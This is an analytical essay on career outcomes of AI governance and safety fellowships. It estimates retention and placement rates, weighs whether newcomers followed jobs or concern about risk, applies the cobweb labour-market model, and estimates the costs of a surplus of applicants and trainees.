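Clay reviewed 647 people who had listed a fellowship from one of nine programmes on LinkedIn. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, classified the jobs by personal judgment, and estimated that about 80% of the fellows were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Clay called this result preliminary and told a reader that the review had no formal definition of working in AI safety.

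The bigger problem is the people Clay couldn't see. Clay thought the profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni. Suppose the programmes had 900 alumni and Clay saw a third of them, 300 people, of whom 240 had stayed in the field. If all the other 600 had left, the true share who stayed would be 240 out of 900, or 27%. If all 600 had stayed, it would be 840 out of 900, or 93%. In general, if Clay saw a share *c* of alumni, the true rate lies between

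0.8 × *c* and 0.8 × *c* + (1 − *c*)

With half of all alumni in the data, the range is 40% to 90%.

The share of MATS alumni working in AI safety could well be lower than the 80% in Clay's data. A reader pointed out that MATS counted 446 alumni, about twice the 218 in the data, and suspected that the missing ones were more likely to have left the field. Someone who has gone into banking, for example, has less reason to keep a three-month AI fellowship on their profile. The reader also thought some senior people might have removed the fellowship to discourage unwanted messages, which would bias the result the other way. It is unlikely that all the missing alumni stayed or that all of them left. If half stayed, the true share would be 60% to 65%. Clay's data also include people who were still on a fellowship. If Clay counted them as working in AI safety, the 80% is too high even for the people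 in the data.

Surveys have a similar problem, because alumni choose whether to answer. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, a little over a quarter of the total if it had about 446 alumni at the time. Its analysis warns of "strong opt-in bias toward engaged alumni" and treats the results as an upper bound. This bias can be large. Suppose a programme has 400 graduates and 240 of them (60%) have stayed in the field. If half of those who stayed answer the survey but only a tenth of those who left do, the programme gets 120 responses from the first group and 16 from the second, and finds that 88% of respondents stayed.

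The fourth premise concerns only graduates without governance roles, so even an accurate retention rate for all graduates wouldn't settle it. Suppose 60 of 100 graduates have governance roles, as at GovAI. If 80 of the 100 are still in AI safety in some form, 20 of the 40 without roles have left. If 93 are still in the field, only 7 of the 40 have left, and if only 60 are, all 40 have left. This is only an illustration, because GovAI's alumni and Clay's profiles are different groups, but all three retention rates are compatible with Clay's data. The share of graduates without roles who left could be anything from about a sixth to all of them.

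### One complete cohort

IAPS published the next steps of all twelve fellows in its first fellowship, which ended in October 2024, so the record covers the whole cohort.

| Next step | Fellows | Details |
|---|---|---|
| New governance job | 5 | Three at The Future Society, a think tank, one at GovAI, and one at the AI Futures Project after finishing a master's degree |
| New job in responsible AI | 1 | Microsoft |
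| Continuing earlier work | 3 | A US cybersecurity agency, the UN's disarmament office, and research affiliated with Oxford University |
| Several posts and projects | 1 | A non-resident post at one think tank, a project with another, and work at New York University |
| Another fellowship | 1 | At RAND, a large research organisation, alongside a doctorate |
| Looking for a role | 1 | UK AI policy |

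Five of the twelve fellows (42%) had or expected a new governance job, assuming the GovAI post was lasting. That is lower than GovAI's 60%, but IAPS reported the plans soon after the fellowship ended, and some of the others may have found lasting roles later. Only one fellow was still looking for a job and had no other work listed. Nobody planned to leave AI policy, although the fellow returning to the cybersecurity agency might work on AI only part of the time.

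These were plans, and IAPS doesn't report how they turned out. The fellows were also unusually experienced. They included a foreign affairs analyst with over a decade in the US government, a former policy director in the Los Angeles mayor's office and an engineer who had managed projects at Tesla and Apple. About five seem to have been near the start of their careers, and three of them got new governance jobs. That is encouraging, but the group is far too small to give a rate for beginners.

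All three fellows who joined The Future Society had worked on its projects during the fellowship. One had led its contribution to parts of the EU's code of practice for AI companies and joined its Berlin team to continue that work. This fits with employers telling MATS that they prefer people they have already worked with. A fellow who spends three months on an independent paper may do equally good work without an employer seeing them do it.

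### Programmes that pay for placements

Horizon reports the highest success rate. According to its call for applications, reposted by Binghamton University, over 90% of alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government after their fellowship. But Horizon's paid placements give its graduates an advantage over most trainees, because they finish with government experience that many other candidates lack and colleagues who can recommend them. A host also had to choose each of them before the placement began.

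Horizon's 90% also covers more kinds of work than GovAI's figure. Horizon counts any full-time role in policy or government, whether or not it concerns AI. One of its examples is a job at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The share working mainly on AI could be much lower. Horizon doesn't say how many alumni the figure is based on or how long after the fellowship it applies.

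Talos Network is more open about its numbers. Its fundraising appeal reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. It doesn't describe what the other 25 did. The appeal also mentions an alumni network of over 100 people, so the 83 may leave some graduates out. If there were exactly 100 alumni and Talos counted only 83 of them, the true rate would be between 58% and 75%. It is also unclear whether Talos counts people on its own six-month placements as having a role, which would affect the rate.

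In an earlier appeal, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Conrad claimed that many placements turn into full-time jobs, but gave no number. Conrad also set targets for 2030 of more than 400 graduates and more than 200 people moved into AI policy careers. Both targets are minimums, but together they suggest that Talos would be content if about half of its graduates went into AI policy. On that view, a graduate who does something else isn't necessarily a failure of the programme.

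ERA and Pivotal give no placement rate. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows and lists 27 alumni who work on reducing AI risks, but it chose them as examples, so the rest haven't necessarily left the field. The list is also partly out of date, since it still places Claire Dennis at GovAI instead of Microsoft. Pivotal names some of the employers its 129 alumni joined, including the AI Security Institute, GovAI and IAPS, but doesn't say how many joined each.

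### Where people go instead

Further fellowships are the best-documented alternative to a job. Clay counted how many people in each programme had done another fellowship before or after it.

| Programme | Profiles | Did a fellowship before | Did another afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
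| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine programmes | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA's high rate may partly reflect fellows moving on to more senior programmes. Clay found 13 direct links between ERA and GovAI, though some of those people went from GovAI to ERA. A former applicant regarded GovAI and MATS as generally more senior than ERA, Pivotal and Talos, but *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* puts GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and Talos at the same level, while acknowledging that the placing of any programme is debatable. A second fellowship isn't always a sign of weak prospects. Jamie Bernardi had been a GovAI fellow and had co-founded BlueDot Impact before joining IAPS as a fellow in 2024.

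The true rates are probably higher than Clay's, because people still on their first fellowship hadn't yet had a chance to do a second, and some people may leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. Clay found nobody who went on from IAPS to another fellowship, but Christian Chung, a 2024 IAPS fellow, planned to continue at RAND. Chung may not have been among Clay's 12 profiles, or may have started the RAND fellowship after Clay collected them.

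Extension grants postpone the job search. Pivotal accepted about 90% of extensions in a recent cohort, so a fellow there could easily spend up to eight months in the programme. Six months after the fellowship, that person would still appear to be working in AI safety, even without a job offer. GovAI checks after a year, which is more informative because most such extensions would have ended by then.

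Some of Pivotal's alumni have started doctorates at Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere. Chung was already doing one at Princeton on how advanced AI affects military strategy. Someone who spends four years studying AI policy at a university contributes to the field during that time and may be a stronger candidate afterwards. But in GovAI's figures, that person would be among the 40% without a longer-term role. Others may study something unrelated and never return to the field. Telling the two groups apart would require a follow-up after about five years.

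**Technical work** explains part of the difference between GovAI's 60% and Clay's 80%. If a governance fellow takes a job testing models for dangerous capabilities, GovAI might count them as working in another field, while Clay would still count them as working in AI safety. Some people move into ordinary AI development. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 were working at the leading AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. One reader thought these moves were the most important thing to measure, because those companies create the risks. Most of the 30 probably came from technical programmes, but Clay didn't give a breakdown.

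**Corporate compliance** isn't listed separately in any of these figures. Rida Fayyaz, the IAPS fellow who joined Microsoft, became a senior technical program manager in responsible AI. A job like that could involve work on severe risks, routine compliance or both. A fair number of graduates plausibly go into compliance, since it has far more jobs than the work they trained for. GovAI would presumably count them under other fields, along with people who left AI altogether.

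Some of the more experienced trainees continue in their previous careers. Christopher Covino stayed at the US cybersecurity agency where he was already a contractor, and advised IAPS part time. Beginners rarely have this option unless a university or employer has kept a place for them.

A few graduates start organisations. GovAI says alumni of its programmes founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for AI companies, and the Safe AI Forum, which organises international discussions. GovAI now offers a one-year salary to people who want to start something new in the field. Founders no longer compete for existing jobs and may create some for other graduates, but there are too few founders to absorb many people. Pivotal counts only "a handful" among its alumni.

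None of the programmes reports on unemployment among its alumni. Soon after the fellowship, Bernardi planned to look for a role in UK AI policy, but this doesn't show that he was out of work for long. GovAI describes the rest of its alumni as mostly in study, temporary roles or other fields, so some may have had no work at all. A programme could easily ask its alumni whether they were looking for a job and for how long, although those who had given up would probably be the least likely to reply.

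### Accounts of long searches

Personal accounts show how a job search can go wrong, but not how often this happens. Most accounts on public forums are by people who weren't fellowship graduates, and many are about looking for operations, communications or technical jobs.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes how Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months trying to move into AI safety. She redesigned an events page for one organisation and rebuilt a website for another as a volunteer, while continuing commercial work to pay the bills. By June 2026, she had some promising leads but no paid contract. Another person making a similar move replied that she had watched talented professionals spend months learning, networking and volunteering, and then leave for other sectors. She added that one of her own career mentors was leaving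 because of family obligations and the need to earn money. Her reply is evidence that the field loses people who want to stay, though it is second-hand and doesn't show how many leave.

Experienced people can also struggle to find a role. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 professionals who were seriously trying to join the field. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to do so. One went through eight selection stages over eight months for a role managing a small team, including a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total. Most of the interviewees came forward after an earlier article on the field's talent pipelines, so people with frustrating experiences were probably more likely to take part. The interviewees also averaged about 15 years' experience, so their accounts don't show what happens to juniors.

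Some long searches succeed. *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* is by someone who reviewed nearly 120 opportunities and sent 24 job applications in 2024, and eventually joined the staff of MATS. Partway through that year, this person would have looked like someone about to leave the field. The number of people who seem lost to the field therefore depends partly on when they are counted.

People who have given up for good are unlikely to post about it on an AI safety forum, so these accounts could understate the losses. They could also overstate them, because a graduate who found a job within a month has little reason to write about the search. The accounts don't show which effect is larger.

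### What happened to rejected applicants

Applicants rejected from fellowships are a separate group because they never got the training. If a suitable person gives up after being rejected, the field has lost someone, but not because it trained too many people. More fellowship places might even have kept that person.

Far more people apply to governance training programs than graduate from them. GovAI alone probably had at least 6,000 applicants in 2025. If one in twenty was suitable and half of those gave up on the field, it would lose 150 people, nearly twice as many as GovAI trained that year. Both shares are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate them.

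*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* looked at 17 programmes and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims about outcomes. Yet the programmes score their applicants and keep their contact details, so they already have a list of people who only just missed out.

Individual accounts differ. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes a friend of the writer who spent more than two hours applying for a university club's introductory course, was rejected, then lost interest and turned to ordinary machine-learning engineering. In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, an applicant whom every programme had rejected got a reply from someone with the same record who nevertheless advised decision-makers at major technology companies. Politicians had cited that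 person's work in parliament twice in the previous year.

*How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* raises the concern that rejection makes people drop out, but doesn't estimate how many do. Almost all the rejection letters it collects encourage people to apply again, and nearly half recommend BlueDot, which isn't much help to someone who has already taken BlueDot's courses. It also reports that somebody is building a shared database of applicants, which would record how close each came to getting a place. Programmes could use the database to find out what became of applicants, if data protection law allows.

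Research on other fellowships shows that it is possible to track what happens to trainees afterward. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* used professional profiles to trace more than 2,000 applicants to four American public-service fellowships. It compared changes in employment over time between fellows and finalists with similar backgrounds who didn't take part. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank but lasted at least eight years from the start of the fellowship.

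The finalists who missed out didn't seem to be unemployed more often than those who were selected. Many worked outside government, and they were more likely to be in universities, consulting, law or private companies. Rejected applicants for AI governance fellowships may fare similarly, although the four American programmes recruit for many kinds of government job and so resemble Horizon more than GovAI.

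MATS could run a small version with its summer 2026 applicants by comparing the 126 people who got offers with the 63 whom mentors ranked but who got none. It would have to treat anyone who later came off the waiting list separately. With groups of that size, a 30-percentage-point difference in the share working in AI safety a year later would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a 10-point difference could easily be luck. To detect a smaller effect, MATS would need to combine several cohorts or share data with other programmes.

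## Whether newcomers followed jobs or changed their view of the risks

People's reasons for entering AI governance affect how long a surplus of trainees would last. Those who came for the jobs will probably go elsewhere when the jobs run out, shrinking the surplus, but people who came because they fear a catastrophe may keep looking for work in the field for years.

Newcomers might choose governance work because of jobs, stipends or career advice (job-market following), or because they have changed their view of the risks or of what would reduce them (threat-model updating). People use a threat model, an account of how AI could cause catastrophe, to decide which work matters.

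A sceptic could argue that the rush into governance was job-market following:

1. Interest rose when jobs and stipends appeared.
2. No new argument about the risks appeared at the same moment.
3. So the jobs and stipends explain the rush.

### Timing and new evidence

The timing only loosely fits the idea that newcomers followed jobs. AI job listings rose during 2023, and applications to GovAI rose 14-fold in 2024. But interest was growing before the new government offices did much hiring. GovAI reports that applications grew more than a hundredfold in the three years to 2024, which implies fewer than 100 at the start. By 2023 there were already 670, about seven times as many. In 2025 listings rose only slightly, while applications nearly doubled. News of a growing field takes time to spread, so some of this growth may be a delayed response to the jobs of 2023.

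Stipends may also have attracted people whatever the job market was like, as they would the undergraduate in Pivotal's example.

The second premise is true of the main arguments, which are old. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. But most of the people who applied in 2024 had probably not been following the subject that long, so the arguments could still have been new to them.

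New evidence can also make a familiar argument more convincing. In 2025, GovAI researchers asked biologists and forecasters how much AI might raise the risk of an epidemic. They found that AI models already had abilities the experts hadn't expected until after 2030. Someone who had thought the danger was real but distant could reasonably change careers as a result. The finding came too late to explain the jump in 2024, but ChatGPT may have had a similar effect on many more people.

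Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the events of 2023 changed the number of jobs and people's beliefs at the same time. A student who read about the Bletchley summit learned that governments were taking talk of catastrophe seriously and that Britain was setting up an office that would need staff. If that student applied to GovAI a few months later, no one could tell from the date of the application which piece of news mattered.

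People can also care about both jobs and the risks. An analyst without a job will probably not reduce the risks much, so even the most worried person has reason to check whether jobs are available. The argument therefore doesn't prove its conclusion, although the conclusion may be true of many applicants.

### Other reasons for choosing governance

Some people may have changed their minds about governments rather than about the risks. In 2019, a person could believe that AI might cause a catastrophe but see little point in working on AI laws, because hardly any government seemed likely to pass any. The EU's AI Act removed that objection. Such a change of mind counts as threat-model updating, even if the person is no more worried than before, because it concerns what would reduce the risks.

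Others move into policy because it suits them. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by a philosophy graduate in Canada who became a programmer and began to fear AI in 2019, when OpenAI released an early language model called GPT-2. The writer studied mathematics part time to prepare for technical work. By early 2023 the writer, who had always been better at the humanities, was burnt out from coding and thought that AI researchers and policymakers kept misunderstanding each other. A policy master's degree seemed a good way to help. The writer had feared AI for four years by then, saw "a clear need" for policy work, and assumed there would be jobs without checking how many there were.

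Money can also let people act on a belief they already hold. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, was given a book on the dangers of advanced AI in his first week at university in 2015, and chose his later degrees to prepare for AI safety work. He began doing safety research on the side in 2022, when he got a grant. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he recalls that the grant settled his doubts about whether the work was financially responsible. Anyone who looked only at when he got the grant and when he began the research would conclude that he did it for the money. Hobbhahn is a technical researcher, but a governance stipend could work the same way.

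Finally, some people trust a career adviser and don't closely study the risks or the job market themselves. They count as following the job market under the definition above, but that label fits poorly if the adviser recommended governance because of the risks.

### What 80,000 Hours advised

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of career paths, swapping it with technical safety research. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives nine reasons for the change. One is that the number of governance roles had grown especially fast and that governments seemed readier to act. Most of the others concern the need for governance or what it could achieve. For example, companies were pushing back against rules meant to reduce the risks, and even a technical breakthrough would need policies to make sure every developer used it.

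80,000 Hours also thought it plausible, though very uncertain, that most bad outcomes would come from dangers other than AI systems with the wrong goals. These include people misusing AI and governments using it to make a dictatorship permanent. Anyone who came to agree would have a good reason to prefer governance, because research that makes a model obey its user gives little protection against a user who wants a weapon. The ranking therefore reflected both jobs and risks, and 80,000 Hours didn't say how much weight it gave each.

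The new ranking came too late to have started the rush. Demand for policy skills on 80,000 Hours' job board had begun rising about a year earlier. GovAI's London fellowships began in January and July in 2025. If the 2024 fellowships kept a similar calendar, and the 2024 total covers only those fellowships, all 9,700 applicants applied before the ranking changed. The new ranking may have contributed to the further rise in 2025.

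80,000 Hours had also recommended governance when the field had almost no job market. An older career profile, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, warned that mentors and open positions were scarce. It added that, until shortly before, researchers could hardly enter the field unless they quickly became one of the top 30 or so people in it. The current guide to US government work still lists low job security and high turnover among the drawbacks. These warnings would have put off a reader who cared only about finding steady work.

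Surveys suggest that such advice matters, but they mostly predate the boom. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked or seemed likely to work on catastrophic risks to name the four biggest influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 66 of them (20%) named 80,000 Hours and 82 (25%) named a university group. Coefficient Giving found some of these people through the organisations that do this outreach, and the answers mainly concern 2020 to 2022. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 61% called it the most influential resource connected with effective altruism, but this is weaker evidence because the respondents already used it.

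### The cobweb model

If newcomers do follow jobs, they may arrive after the jobs have gone. Economists describe this with the cobweb model, which assumes that training takes time and that students choose a career based on what graduates earn now instead of what they will earn when the course ends. Richard Freeman applied it to American engineers from 1948 to 1972 in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). 80,000 Hours explained the model to its readers in *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* (2015), long before the boom in AI governance.

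The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* gives the example of NASA, whose creation in 1958 suddenly increased demand for engineers. No extra engineers could graduate for about four years, so pay rose. High pay drew more students into engineering, and pay fell when they all graduated together. Enrolment then dropped, which led to another shortage.

To illustrate the cycle with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 engineers, who earn $40,000 each. For every extra $1,000 of pay, 10 more people become engineers and employers want 20 fewer. A new space agency then raises demand by 600 engineers at every level of pay.

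Only 1,000 engineers exist, so pay has to rise by $30,000, to $70,000, before employers stop trying to hire more. Seeing that pay, 300 more students train as engineers. Employers will hire all 1,300 only if pay falls to $55,000, which discourages the next group of students.

| Round | Time with a four-year course | Time with a three-month course | Engineers | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At once | At once | 1,000 | $70,000 |
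| 2 | 4 years | 3 months | 1,300 | $55,000 |
| 3 | 8 years | 6 months | 1,150 | $62,500 |
| 4 | 12 years | 9 months | 1,225 | $58,750 |

The market is moving towards 1,200 engineers earning $60,000. If students could foresee this, the number of engineers would go straight to 1,200 without the swings.

Students seem to have some foresight. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found that engineering enrolment responds strongly to career prospects, but that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fits the data reasonably well. However, it can be hard to tell from the data whether people are forecasting. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* reports that a cobweb model of occupational choice fitted almost as well as one in which people forecast sensibly. A rise in applications to GovAI likewise can't show whether the applicants expected the hiring boom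 to last.

A three-month fellowship is too short to produce the classic cobweb cycle. In the table, a market with a three-month course almost settles within nine months, while one with a four-year course takes 12 years. Kuehn and Salzman attribute the cycles in engineering to its long, fixed curriculum and the difficulty of replacing engineers with other workers. They note that most labour markets don't have such cycles. Governance employers, by contrast, can hire lawyers or civil servants who haven't done a fellowship.

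The delay is longer for people who take the whole route. Someone who applies three months before a fellowship starts, spends three months on it and then takes a one-year research post will need a lasting job about 18 months after applying. Degrees take longer. The Canadian programmer chose a master's in 2023, finished it about two years later, and then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy without getting an interview. In hindsight, the programmer thought that cuts to public spending had been predictable. This resembles the mistake the cobweb model describes, although the programmer was responding to a need rather than to high pay.

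The cobweb model also fits badly because fellowships with a fixed number of places reject extra applicants, whereas in engineering more students eventually mean more engineers. Programmes and their funders decide how many people graduate, so any cobweb cycle in AI governance probably depends on their expectations rather than those of applicants.

### Why programmes and funders expanded

Programmes attribute their growth mainly to employer demand. GovAI's report on 2024 cites a rapid rise in demand for governance talent. When it added its applied track in 2026, GovAI said organisations increasingly wanted people for operations, communications and policy engagement. In this sense GovAI was following the job market, though its applicants may not have been.

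Funders give a reason for training people that depends less on current vacancies. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes the aim as building society's capacity to deal with the risks. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that makes these grants, argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on an important problem almost doubles their own impact. That could justify training people before the jobs exist, but those people will eventually need useful work to do.

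The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Kairos, a nonprofit that runs a mentoring programme and supports university groups, later raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. It had doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six. Two-year funding can make training slower to respond to changes in hiring than a three-month course would be. If employers stopped hiring a month after such a grant, the training could continue for almost two years.

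Funders called for specialists as well as beginners. Hazell's *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (December 2023) described twelve kinds of people Open Philanthropy hoped would apply for its career grants. The list drew partly on conversations with governance experts about what the field lacked. Eleven of the twelve already had a profession or specialism, such as designing chips, protecting a technology company's data or negotiating treaties. The exception was someone with the research and writing skills to become a journalist. A student who had heard only that AI governance needed people would not have known that most of these profiles described people with existing expertise.

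### Tests that could separate the motives

US government hiring shrank in 2025, but applications nearly doubled at GovAI and more than tripled at Horizon, which places people in government. If applicants were mainly following government jobs, applications should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly at Horizon than at GovAI.

This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the claim that newcomers followed jobs. Jobs outside the US government hadn't disappeared, and shorter application forms and wider advertising may have hidden a fall in interest. Officials who had lost their jobs may also have applied to fellowships for the stipend. A fairer test would compare Americans who wanted federal jobs with applicants from countries where hiring held up. Programmes already ask applicants where they can work, so they could probably make this comparison using their existing forms.

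Another test is whether people stay in governance without a post. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* counts repeat fellowships, but these are ambiguous evidence of commitment because they usually come with a stipend. Leaving is also weak evidence that someone was following jobs. The Canadian programmer ran out of energy and gave up about a year after a government internship, but still thought the work mattered. How long someone can search depends on savings and family as well as on belief. Better evidence of concern about the risks would be people turning down a better-paid job in corporate compliance, or taking one and continuing to work on severe risks in their spare time.

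Project topics might also reveal people's motives. People who follow jobs should choose subjects that appear in adverts, while people who have changed their view of the risks should choose subjects that new evidence has made more worrying. GovAI's research shows signs of both. In 2024 much of it concerned computing power and rules for the most advanced models. In 2025 GovAI built up a team to study how people might use AI in attacks. It also did more work for American policymakers, for example on how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs, a task the US government had given the department in its AI Action Plan.

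Staff, who already had jobs, did most of that work. Fellows choose their own projects, so the project titles would be better evidence. Somebody could sort the titles by cohort and compare them with the job adverts and research findings from the previous six months. Even then, a fellow might pick a topic because a good supervisor was available.

### What people say about their motives

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking why people applied for governance fellowships after 2023, or a collection of their application essays. The direct evidence consists of older surveys and a few personal accounts.

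*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* includes answers from 61 people connected with an introductory AI safety course, the vast majority of whom planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. People following the job market and people who feared AI and wanted to help would probably both give this answer, so it is weak evidence for either motive. The analysis also covers a survey from early 2021, in which people working in industry were much more interested than academics in jobs, internships and fellowships, while academics more often wanted reading lists and project ideas. Interest in jobs may therefore depend partly on how secure someone's current position is.

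In the personal accounts, concern about AI usually comes before the job. Catherine Brewer, who makes governance grants at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours before university and became interested in AI safety by arguing about it with friends in Oxford's effective altruism group. She applied to the programme that became ERA because someone in the group suggested it. She then did a GovAI fellowship and took a job at Open Philanthropy. Another grantmaker, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, says a career grant and the GovAI fellowship helped them enter the field sooner, but that they would probably have reached AI governance anyway.

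These are success stories, and the writer who collected them admits to choosing them selectively. In the discussion of *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, one person describes spending six months thinking about which problems mattered most, reading 80,000 Hours and applying for "fellowship after fellowship without success". This person, too, seems to have first wanted to do good and then looked for a way into the field.

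People who write on AI safety forums are more likely than most applicants to care about the risks. Someone who found a fellowship on a website of funded opportunities, applied in an afternoon and forgot about it has no reason to post there. Such people could have sent thousands of GovAI's 18,000 applications, or very few. Forum posts are therefore better evidence about committed newcomers than about newcomers as a whole.

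Application essays would have a different bias, because applicants know that selectors want people who care about the subject. A programme could get more honest answers with an anonymous survey after it had made its decisions. The most useful questions would be when people first worried about a catastrophe from AI, first considered governance, and first saw a job or stipend they wanted. The programme could also ask what else they had applied for that month. Someone whose other applications were all for AI safety programmes probably had a different motive from someone who had also applied for schemes in public health, energy and trade.

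## Whether a surplus of trainees does harm, and what could reduce it

Even if several graduates compete for each role open to newcomers, this doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off. Employers may gain from the competition, and graduates who go elsewhere may use what they learned. Nobody has measured these benefits or the harms, so weighing them depends on arguments and rough estimates.

### How a surplus could be useful

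An employer with more candidates can usually hire a better one, but the benefit of each extra candidate soon shrinks. Suppose candidates' ability follows a bell curve and the employer's tests predict performance moderately well, with a correlation of 0.5. The top scorer out of 10 candidates would perform, on average, at about the 78th percentile of all candidates. With 100 candidates, that rises to about the 89th percentile, and with 1,000 to about the 95th. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates therefore raises the hire's expected performance by about six percentile points, while the candidates together spend ten times as long applying. The gain is even smaller if the extra 900 are weaker than the first 100.

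A surplus could also act as a reserve. Governments sometimes start hiring suddenly, as Britain did in 2023, and could expand faster if trained people were already waiting. But a fellowship takes only three months, so programmes could train more beginners after a government announced new posts. People with several years' experience would be a much more valuable reserve. An unplaced graduate might gain that experience by working in, say, a trade ministry while keeping up with AI. GovAI held its first alumni reunion in 2025 and planned more contact with former fellows, which may help, though it falls short of the regular training that military reservists get.

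The best argument for a surplus is probably that graduates take their knowledge to other institutions. A graduate who joins a health ministry may notice an AI risk that colleagues would miss. But programmes can also teach people who already work there. Sixteen people completed GovAI's remote, part-time Policy Program in 2025, and GovAI planned an autumn 2026 round for congressional staff, federal officials and think tank researchers. Most of these students already have jobs, so the course can spread knowledge without adding many people to the competition for governance roles.

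### How a surplus could do harm

Job applications take up a lot of graduates' time. If each of the 400 job-seeking graduates in the middle estimate sends 24 applications and spends three hours on each, that is 72 hours per person, or nearly two weeks of full-time work. Together, they would spend 28,800 hours applying for 99 roles. Graduates would spend some of this time applying even without a surplus, but they would probably need fewer applications to find work.

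Searching for months is also riskier for people without savings, so a field that hires this way will select partly for wealth. If two equally good graduates each send two applications a month, with a 2.5% chance of success each time, the one who can afford to search for six months has a 26% chance of finding a job, and the one who can afford 18 months has a 60% chance.

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models the decision to leave a job and search full time. In simplified form, the search is worthwhile if

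*p* × *n* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that one application succeeds, *n* is the number of applications per year, *V* is the total extra value of the new job, and *C* is the yearly cost of searching, including lost pay. With 24 applications a year, a job worth £100,000 more than the old one, and a yearly cost of £30,000, the search breaks even if *p* is 1.25%, or 1 in 80. The model assumes that people who fail can return to their old job, which its writer considers optimistic.

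One could fairly reply that adults are entitled to take this gamble for work they think important, and that fellowship stipends reduce the risk. But people can only judge the gamble if they know roughly what *p* is, and the main programmes publish too little for them to work it out.

Training also takes up supervisors' time. IAPS plans to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027, each of whom will have weekly meetings with a mentor, a manager and a career coach. If each meeting lasts an hour, that comes to 1,350 hours over ten weeks, or about three-quarters of a full-time year. Only 450 of those hours come from mentors, who are the hardest to replace, though reading drafts would add more. But IAPS usually has fellows work on their mentor's existing projects, so a capable fellow may save a mentor more time than the meetings take.

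A surplus may put pressure on newcomers to agree with employers. An employer with a hundred suitable candidates can choose people who share its view of the risks, which it couldn't do if it had only one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, so a newcomer who doubts the funder's priorities might worry about putting off several employers at once.

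Still, an organisation that exists to reduce severe risks has good reason to want staff who take them seriously. GovAI also looks for intellectual honesty and comfort in expressing uncertainty, which should favour people willing to disagree. No study seems to have compared the opinions of accepted and rejected applicants, so the pressure to conform could be strong or barely exist.

### The cost of applying to GovAI

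Applicants spent a lot of time on GovAI's 18,000 applications in 2025, but the total depends on how long each one took. The low assumption below is 42 minutes. HRreview's *How long is too long* reports this as the average time spent on a job application in a British survey of 3,000 workers by the job site Totaljobs. The middle assumption is 3 hours, the midpoint of Pivotal's past estimate of 2 to 4 hours for its own application. The high assumption is the average time yeedrag spent on the written forms for seven programmes, before any tests or interviews.

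GovAI's 81 fellows worked for about 39,000 hours in total, assuming 40 hours a week for 12 weeks.

| Assumption | Hours per application | Total hours | Full-time years (1,800 hours) | Total compared with fellows' working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 12,600 | 7 | 0.3 times |
| Middle | 3 | 54,000 | 30 | 1.4 times |
| High | 5 | 90,000 | 50 | 2.3 times |

If the average application took more than about 2 hours and 10 minutes, applicants spent more time applying, in total, than the fellows spent working. IAPS estimated that its own 2026 form would take 2 hours, according to a call reposted by Opportunity Desk. The two totals may therefore have been similar, which is a lot of applicant time for a programme that trains 81 people. At £20 an hour, the rate in Pivotal's undergraduate example, 54,000 hours would be worth about £1.1 million, slightly more than 81 stipends of £12,000.

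Applicants may spend less time than the table shows, because many reuse answers or have AI write them. The table leaves out later rounds, which matter less because fewer people reach them. If one applicant in ten did a three-hour work test, that would add 5,400 hours, and GovAI pays people for its work tests.

This harm comes from competition to enter training, not from a surplus of graduates, so reducing one problem may not reduce the other.

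### Preparing people for jobs that are hard to fill

Some remedies add jobs, and others help employers fill posts that would otherwise stay empty. A third kind only changes who gets a job or when people start looking.

GovAI launched its Applied Track in summer 2026 to prepare people for jobs other than research, such as operations and communications. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invited fellows to choose their own projects, with two weeks to explore ideas and ten to carry one out. For winter 2027, GovAI and partner organisations propose the projects instead. Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships* lists two funders, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, among the organisations that have proposed projects. The change should help fellows, since employers often prefer people they have already worked with.

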